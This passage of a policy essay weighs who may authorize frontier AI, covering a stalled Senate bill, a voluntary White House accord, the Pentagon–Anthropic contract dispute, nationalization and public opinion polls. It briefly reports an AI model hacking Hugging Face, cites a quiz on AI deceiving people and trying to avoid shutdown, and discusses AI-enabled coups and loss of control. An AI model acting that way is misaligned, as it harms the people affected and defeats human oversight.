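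American companies mostly have only weak permission to build frontier AI. Congress has considered the subject at length but hasn't decided it. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, so we can infer very little from the bill's failure about what the other 99 senators think of the risk. Talks between the parties on AI safety had also stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

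President Trump came closer to strong permission that same day, when he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He is an elected official who had heard the calls for limits and rejected them. But he was speaking about growth and beating China, so his promise is weak evidence that he judged a 10% chance of extinction acceptable. A president also can't make that judgment for Congress.

Congress itself could give strong permission without issuing any licenses. If it passed a law that stopped the states from regulating AI and put no federal rules in their place, its members would have voted to let the companies go ahead, and voters would know whom to blame. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that senators were negotiating in September, which would also have overridden state AI laws, but in exchange for new federal powers.

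A state can be partly responsible for a risk that it never authorized. In the 1920s and 1930s, smoke from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. Canada had not run the smelter or ordered the smoke, but the tribunal held it responsible in 1941 because a state may not let people on its territory cause serious injury in another country by fumes. On similar reasoning, Ghana might hold the United States responsible for what OpenAI does, although the United States would first have to agree to arbitration, as Canada did.

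A state that tolerates the risk is therefore answerable for it, but its toleration doesn't give the company a right to impose that risk. It is easy to confuse the state's being answerable with the company's having a right, because in both cases the government let it happen.

### The "morally binding" accord

Around the time of Cruz's objection, though it is unclear which came first, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI.

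The companies promised to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, to hire an independent auditor to check those controls, and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The text left open turning these steps into law "over time", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It provided no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

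*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

An outside auditor is an improvement over a company that checks itself. An outsider might notice a problem that the staff have stopped seeing, and a board that has read a bad report can't later claim ignorance. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and under the accord it can release the model even after a damning report. An internal team has the same weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its AI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

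The president's signature doesn't make the accord a public authorization, because he didn't approve any model, set a limit on the danger, or gain the power to stop a release. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and under the accord that would still be OpenAI's decision.

Trump described accountability by saying that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. Companies already faced that threat of failure and lawsuits before they signed, and lawyers had already filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Such threats also do too little to deter a company that cannot pay the damages it owes.

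The government has also kept some of its own involvement secret. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but wouldn't disclose what it contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The large AI companies had read it, but developers of open-source models had mostly been left out (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it.

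Keeping the exact tests secret is reasonable, since a company could train its model to pass them and an enemy could learn which attacks the government fears. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know what counts as passing. Companies publish their own safety frameworks, so on this point government involvement produced a less open standard than the companies' own.

### Licenses and bans

A licensing law would settle the question of authorization much more clearly. Congress would decide how much danger is acceptable, or tell a regulator how to decide, and a company would have to show that its model was within the limit. The draft Senate bill would have done some of this by letting the federal government block unsafe models, in addition to giving AI companies a duty of care.

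Licensing only the release of a model does nothing about theft or accidents before release. To cover those dangers, the regulator would have to license the training run, before there is a model to test, and judge it by the amount of computing power, the results of smaller models and the developer's safety plan. A regulator might reasonably refuse many licenses on that evidence, which is one reason companies dislike the idea.

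If releasing a model required a license, a particular official would also have to approve the release. Voters couldn't fire that official directly, but they could remove the president who appointed the official, and a committee of Congress could make the official explain the decision on television. Currently, nobody in government has to explain why OpenAI may release its next model, because that isn't a government decision.

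A license can also protect the company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the catheter before it went on sale barred the patient's main claims under state law. If Congress licensed AI models without preserving the right to sue, a victim could lose in court because a regulator had mistakenly approved a model. Congress could easily preserve that right, as it has for many other products.

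A ban would be the clearest use of public authority, because it would refuse permission altogether. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill's definitions would make people who build today's AI criminals. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

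*Reason*'s objection is to where the line is drawn, which a legislature can change. A harder problem is that an American ban wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory. That bears on whether a ban would work, but it doesn't give American companies a right to build the technology if Congress has told them to stop. A ban would also need to cover the government's own laboratories, or it would only shift the risk from companies to the Pentagon.

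### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The February dates come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

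Besides threatening to end the contract, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage American systems. He had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders for national defense. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He also argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons by themselves.

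Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that military contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on unrelated work. He issued the formal determination on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

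Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and so far the courts have disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation before her "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but barred it from using its other powers to punish a company for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

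On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges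 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request appeared to be still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

### Who may build it and who may use it

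OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. That weekend its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a public debate on whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. He added that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what people can do.

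The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* gives Altman credit for raising the question but notes some reasons for cynicism. OpenAI claimed that its contract contained the same safeguards the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic. Altman also stopped short of proposing that the government take over his company, and concluded that governments and AI companies might need closer partnerships.

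Altman's question combines two questions. One is who may create the risk by building a model that could get out of control or help someone make a biological weapon. The other is who may decide what people do with a finished model. The dispute between Hegseth and Amodei shows that these are separate, because it concerned only the second. Hegseth never objected to Anthropic training more powerful versions of Claude, and if he had won completely, Anthropic would still have decided how dangerous a model to build.

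Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how their armies fight. A company that could veto a military policy would replace the public's will with its own, which is what Cordelli objects to in privatization. But Anthropic had no such veto, because the Pentagon could buy from another company and promptly did. Pfizer similarly blocked the sale of its drugs for lethal injections in 2016. The death penalty remained legal, but states had to find another way to carry it out. A refusal would look much more like a veto if Anthropic made the only model that could do the job.

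"Any lawful use" is also less democratic than it sounds, because it covers whatever Congress has not forbidden, including uses that nobody in Congress had imagined when it wrote the relevant laws. For example, American agencies have bought citizens' location data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would need to collect it themselves. A capable model could combine millions of such records into a profile of almost everyone. To argue that this is lawful, the Pentagon would have to treat the lack of a prohibition as permission, as the AI companies do when they build the model.

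Anthropic's refusal had a moral advantage whether or not the company was right about surveillance. People and companies generally need less authority to decline to take part in something than to act, and training a model that might kill everyone is an act. So it is consistent to think that Anthropic was entitled to refuse Hegseth but not to build Claude's successors without public permission. It is also consistent to hold that Congress should license the models but leave their makers free to turn down military work.

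The Pentagon's position is that companies make AI and the government decides how to use it. The Strategist argues that this division of labor is defensible for particular military uses under civilian oversight, but that it probably can't last, because AI will become too important for governments to be only customers and occasional regulators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has agreed that society has a right to a say in how people use AI. It would be a larger concession to agree that society also has a right to a say in whether companies build it.

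When a government buys from a company, it can also be harder for victims to get compensation. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of any dangers it knew about. The government is often immune from suits over its design choices. A family in Boyle's position may therefore have no one to sue, even though both the company and the government took part in the design decision.

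AI companies might struggle to use the government contractor defense, because nobody can write precise specifications for how a general-purpose model will behave. But a court could accept it for a military version built to the Pentagon's instructions.

### Orders to a company

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, he might have been able to make Anthropic serve the Pentagon first. It is much less clear whether he could have made the company remove its restrictions or retrain Claude. Congress wrote the law in 1950 with steel and ammunition in mind, and courts have never decided whether an order for a product can require a company to make a different and more dangerous one.

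Such an order would have had some public authorization, since Congress passed the law and voters can remove the president who uses it. But the authorization is very general, and a vote to let presidents speed up tank production is poor evidence that Congress would accept an AI model with its safeguards removed. A company ordered to supply a modified model it thought was unsafe would have to comply, and the act would protect it from liability for any harm that resulted.

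Presidents can also use the Defense Production Act to find out what AI companies are doing. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order that relied on it to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. The reports went to the government, not the public, but they gave some officials information they wouldn't otherwise have had. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reversal shows that a safeguard gives the public little security when a president can revoke it alone.

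### Allies and shareholders

In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed developing frontier AI through a partnership of companies and governments, led by the United States with its allies. His plan also includes domestic licensing, an international inspection agency and an agreement to control the supply of advanced chips. The agency and the chip agreement are modeled on nuclear inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

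An allied project would give more people a government with a say in the project. The NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia have roughly 1.2 billion people, about 14% of humanity, compared with 4% for the United States alone. The fisherman in Ghana would still have no representative, and the chip agreement might prevent his government from starting its own project.

Much would depend on whether the allies could stop anything. The secret promises in the Quebec Agreement didn't stop Congress from cutting Britain off in 1946. An ally that wanted real control would need a public treaty and probably some of the computers on its own soil. Even then, its minister might approve a training run in a classified meeting, and voters would only find out later.

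Nick Bostrom, who helped create the race model, prefers that AGI be built by private companies with owners all over the world. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that these companies sell shares to investors in every country, under the law of their host country. Foreigners with a stake in a company's success would have less reason to fear it or to start a rival project. The arrangement would also rely on corporate law and property rights, which already exist, whereas an international agency would have to start from nothing.

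Under Bostrom's model, the company and the host government could each say no to a dangerous plan. Suppose that each would wrongly approve one dangerous plan in five. If they judged independently, the chance that both would approve it is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

That is one in 25, a fivefold improvement. But if both badly want to beat China, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case the second check adds nothing. The Anthropic dispute also shows what can happen to a company that refuses. A company's veto is only worth having if the government can't punish the company for using it, and the two courts disagree about roughly whether it can.

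If the fisherman could afford shares, they would give him a small claim on the benefits. Dividing a $1 trillion company equally among 8.3 billion people would give each about $120 of stock. Bostrom's model doesn't divide it equally, so pension funds and rich investors would own nearly all of it. Bostrom can fairly reply that this is still wider than ownership by one government. But shareholders would vote in proportion to their holdings, and a person's claim not to die in an accident doesn't depend on how much stock they own.

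### Taking over the companies

The best-known argument for a state project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought leaving superintelligence to a startup was as absurd as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. In his view, only the government could protect the models from Chinese spies, and only it had a tested chain of command for weapons that powerful. He expected AI companies to become something like defense contractors, so the state would have direct control without necessarily buying their shares.

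The Strategist makes a broader case for state involvement. It argues that a state exists to serve all its people and, if democratic, answers to them, which gives it a legitimacy that no ordinary company can have. It adds that self-improving AI could turn one company's small lead into an insurmountable one. The public might then face a private monopoly over the most important technology in the world, and by then it would be late to start regulating.

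Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that putting advanced AI under central government control could be worse than the risks it is meant to prevent. He reasons that a state with enough surveillance and force to control all advanced AI would itself threaten human freedom and perhaps survival. He also doubts that treaties would hold, since governments have secretly broken arms agreements. He prefers to deal with particular harms through existing law, industry standards and cooperation between countries.

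Thierer is most convincing about worldwide control and less so about a law that covers a handful of companies, because the government can inspect a few huge data centers without watching everyone's laptop. His preference for dealing with harms as they appear suits mistakes that people can correct, but not extinction.

How the government takes over matters as much as whether it does. In 1952, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills for the government. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't do this without authority from Congress. A president who seized OpenAI on his own initiative would have the same problem. He would have replaced one person's unauthorized decision with another's, although voters could remove him.

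To pass a nationalization law, members of Congress would have to debate who runs the AI laboratory, what it may build and when it must stop. Nobody has yet made these decisions on the public's behalf. Congress could also make them in a licensing law, but it might never pass one, and that is the strongest argument for nationalization.

### What a state project could make worse

A government laboratory would probably be more secret than OpenAI. California's disclosure law couldn't bind it, because states generally can't regulate the federal government. Employees who talk to an outside evaluator now risk losing their jobs, but at a government laboratory they would risk prison. Someone like Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might be in charge, since he chairs the body overseeing the September accord.

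Some of that secrecy would be worthwhile, since a stolen model could be as dangerous as a released one. Congress now has intelligence committees, which it lacked when it paid for the original Manhattan Project. Their members could see classified safety reports and question the staff. But they couldn't tell voters what they had learned, so the public would have to trust a few people whose judgment it couldn't check. A nationalization law could require the laboratory to publish its safety limits, its accidents and the names of the officials who approve each training run, none of which would help anyone steal a model.

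Concentrated power is a more serious worry. A government already has an army and the power to arrest people, which a company lacks even if it has the best AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom can refuse. AI that does their work would remove this obstacle, and its builders could make it loyal to one person. The head of a company could also use such AI to seize power, but a head of state would start much closer to success.

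Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its AI, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, that could weaken people's ability to check their government. Scarry thinks that soldiers in effect ratify a war by agreeing to fight it, and a government with autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers to agree. Mass surveillance would help a government find the people organizing against it. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic in February 2026, Amodei would have been an official refusing an instruction. Hegseth could have replaced him, and there would have been no contract dispute for the courts to hear.

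Private companies still can't be relied on to protect democracy. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract within days, and another company might have accepted any terms. The protection comes from having several institutions that can refuse, including courts and a legislature. A state project could keep some of these if Congress designed it to. For example, Congress could put different officials in charge of training and military use, so that the people who wanted a weapon couldn't also decide that it was safe.

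A state project could also worsen the race with China. Merging five American companies into one would end the race among them, which might give the engineers more time for safety. But a foreign government would probably see the merged project as a military program. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, is also what makes racing dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack before the superintelligence was finished, and losing control of something that powerful would be catastrophic for everyone, including the winner.

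The argument assumes that rivals can see who is ahead and act on it, which may not be true. The argument does fit how leaders talk. On the day of the White House accord, Trump described AI as a contest with China that would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". The two governments had agreed only a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything, because the United States was leading.

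One advantage states have over companies is that they can sign treaties. A government that controlled its country's only frontier project could promise a rival that it would stop the project, and could let inspectors into a few known buildings to confirm it. A government could make the same promise without owning OpenAI, just as it agreed to ban chemical weapons without owning the chemical companies, but it would need a law that could make OpenAI stop.

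## Whom the public would trust

In March and April 2025 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed 2,000 American adults about increasingly capable AI systems and asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that "none of the above" was the most common answer. Of the people who chose some arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

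### None of the above

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for many respondents, since the list had no "don't know" option. But people could also choose it because they distrusted everyone on the list or wanted someone who wasn't on it. Earlier in the survey, respondents rated how important it was for a "responsible entity" to oversee the most capable systems, with the US government and a nonprofit organization given as examples. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher, including 48% who chose 10. Yet the list of possible operators didn't include a nonprofit, a university or a scientific body.

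The question is also about who should operate the systems, while Sargent and colleagues mostly discuss who should oversee them. Someone who wants companies to run AI and the government to inspect it, as with American nuclear reactors, could reasonably have answered "private firms", "the US government" or "a public-private partnership".

To see what kinds of people gave each answer, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression. It estimates how a person's other answers and characteristics change the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above":

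$$\ln\frac{P(\text{option})}{P(\text{none of the above})} = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

The *x*'s include how important a person considers monitoring AI, as well as their age, income and sex. Each option has its own *a* and *b*'s. The table shows some of the *b*'s as the change in odds for one extra point on the rating scale, all else being equal.

| One point higher on | US government | Private firms | Public-private partnership | Multinational partnership |
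|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +12% | −9% | No clear effect | +23% |
| Importance of US leadership in AI | +26% | +19% | +28% | +18% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership in AI | +14% | +11% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People who care more about monitoring are less inclined to trust companies. Take two people who are alike except that one rates monitoring at 5 and the other at 10. The second person's odds of choosing the US government over private firms are higher by a factor of

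$$e^{5 \times (0.111 + 0.097)} \approx 2.8$$

Concern about China, by contrast, was associated with more support for both the US government and private firms, by similar amounts. People who worried about a foreign rival seem to have wanted an American in charge, without caring much whether it was an official or an executive. Men's odds of choosing private firms were about 2.6 times women's. These are associations, so they don't show that making someone more worried about monitoring would change their choice.

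Partnerships may be popular partly because they are vague, which lets people imagine whichever partner they prefer making the final decisions. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey that made the trade-off clearer by requiring people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own AI. Coordination led by only 49% to 41%.

### Government, companies or experts

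The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found much more support for government than RAND's survey might suggest. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 62% preferred government-led safety standards, 24% preferred company-led ones and 14% weren't sure. The poll offered no third option, and its company-led option was less attractive because it also let companies judge whether they were meeting their own standards. The government-led option left companies free to build and own the models, so the 62% shows support for regulation, but the poll didn't measure support for nationalization.

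Other pollsters got quite different results by letting people give more than one answer. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey in which about as many people wanted companies to write shared rules as wanted the government to write rules for companies. Fathom found more trust in technology companies than in federal agencies. But Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) required people to say who should generally win a dispute about safety, and far more chose the government.

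| Survey | What people could choose | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | One side to lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight | One side to have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | More than one source of rules | 54% | 53% acting together, 16% each alone |
| Fathom | More than one body they trust to govern AI | 51% federal agencies, 37% elected officials | 61% |

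One person could consistently hold all the majority views in this table. She might think OpenAI understands AI better than any government agency, want both OpenAI and the government to help write the rules, and still want the government to have the final say if they disagree. Similarly, patients trust surgeons to operate but expect someone else to decide who can be one.

Independent experts get strong support when surveys include them as an option. In Fathom's survey, 71% trusted them to govern AI. In Gallup's, 72% wanted them to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. These results make it more likely that some people who answered "none of the above" in RAND's survey wanted a scientific body.

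In autumn 2025, the pollster Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, commissioned the survey. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts international scientific organizations first and national government agencies a very close second. Bryson Gillette's slides, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), put independent scientific organizations third and technology companies fourth.

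The slides also group people by their scores on a quiz about AI. The 15% with the lowest scores most often chose the technology companies, while the 24% with the highest scores preferred scientists. People who already worried about AI may have scored higher because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and try to avoid being shut down, so the difference may not mean that understanding the technology makes people trust companies less. People who called themselves experts were, like the low scorers, relatively open to letting the companies decide.

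Companies did much better in a poll about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, on February 25, 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while only 29% thought they should have to give the military full access.

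This is compatible with wanting the government to set safety standards, because the poll was about a company's right to refuse a use, not its right to build a dangerous model. The result also doesn't show that people trust companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%. The military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% weren't sure.

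### How the question shapes the answer

In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose a nearly identical ban over mandatory safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as mostly a rejection of having no rules, which seems right.

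Leaving out a "not sure" option also makes opinion look firmer than it is. Verasight found 81% support for letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system, but respondents could only choose support or oppose. When the same people were asked who should have the final say in safety disputes and could answer "not sure," 35% did. Morning Consult found that 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, so many of them were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

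Naming a bill's sponsor may also affect support for it. Verasight asked about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told half of its respondents that the bill came from Bernie Sanders and the other half only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. With about 840 people in each half, that gap could easily be chance. Both figures suggest considerable openness to public ownership, at least among people who have just heard of the idea.

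Many of these sponsors have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute released its survey alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Fathom wants independent experts to have a larger role in governing AI, and its poll found that people trust them most. I see no sign that anyone invented results, but sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to headline. So it helps that Gallup also found strong support for independent testing.

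### Which government and which company

Most Americans have little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a May CBS News poll, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, and large majorities thought companies were encouraging AI use to gain more power and to replace workers (*most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

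Distrust of the government partly reflects who runs it. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

Many Americans also seem to judge the president's power to use nuclear weapons by who is president, although whoever wins the next election will have the same power. El Baz, in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*, reports a poll taken while Biden was president, in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president alone having the power to authorize a nuclear strike, including 73% of Republicans but only 48% of Democrats. In February 2026, 59% had little or no trust in Trump to make the right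 decisions about using nuclear weapons, including 92% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, but the partisan reversal is too large for that to explain all of it.

Some people who are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons don't want anyone else to share it. In a UMass Amherst survey, 56% of the general public wanted much stricter conditions for a nuclear launch, but only about a third of those people, or 19% of the public, wanted another authority besides the president. Opinion can also change quickly. Support for sole authority fell by 10 percentage points among veterans and serving troops in June 2025, as Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. By the end, 32% of the whole sample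 had backed it, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*.

Public trust also varies widely within government and within the private sector. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 61% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 27% in the presidency and 9% in Congress. For technology companies the figure was 20%, and for big business 17%, but for small business it was 67%, higher than for the military. So Americans don't seem to distrust companies just for being private. An AI project run by the Army might start with much more public trust than one run by a committee of Congress, even though voters can remove members of Congress but not generals.

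Being a state doesn't earn much trust by itself either. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans about countries that have nuclear weapons, 84% were concerned about North Korea having them, 80% about Russia, 49% about the United States, and 30% about Britain or France. Americans can vote on who controls their own arsenal, but more of them were concerned about it than about France's, which is much smaller.

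All of these surveys polled Americans. For the fisherman in Ghana, the US government would be "a foreign government" on RAND's list. Among RAND's respondents, each extra point of concern about monitoring cut the odds of choosing a foreign government by about 31%. If Ghanaians think the same way, those who worry most about AI would be especially reluctant to leave it to the US government.

### From trust to permission

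If 90% of people everywhere trusted a partnership of governments and companies to run advanced AI, that would be a good practical reason to set one up. Sargent and colleagues cite research that links trust in institutions to acceptance of new technologies and compliance with the rules. People would also be more likely to listen if a regulator they trusted warned them about a dangerous model, and a later government would find that regulator harder to abolish.

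In some theories, public acceptance is also part of legitimacy. Weber defined legitimacy entirely by people's beliefs, which the political theorist David Beetham thought was a mistake. Beetham argued that power is legitimate if it follows the rules, people's shared beliefs justify those rules, and people express their consent through actions such as voting.

Surveys are evidence about shared beliefs. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements that come without a counterargument, so the true figure may be lower. But the Future of Life Institute's survey used a different format, and 64% still said that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built. If companies build it without that proof, they will have trouble justifying their power under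 Beetham's second condition.

However, answering a survey isn't consent. RAND's respondents weren't authorizing anyone to do anything, and they couldn't withdraw their answers if an operator turned out to be reckless. The question also didn't mention a chance of dying. You might trust your brother-in-law more than anyone else to drive your children to school, but that doesn't give him permission to risk their lives on the way. He might even be a poor driver whom you trust slightly more than the alternatives.

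A survey of 2,000 people that did ask whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction would be better evidence of what people want. It still couldn't give permission on behalf of everyone else because, unlike an election, it wouldn't give them a vote. An institution can also have authority without much trust. Only 9% of Americans have much confidence in Congress, but if Congress required licenses for frontier AI, OpenAI would still have to get one.
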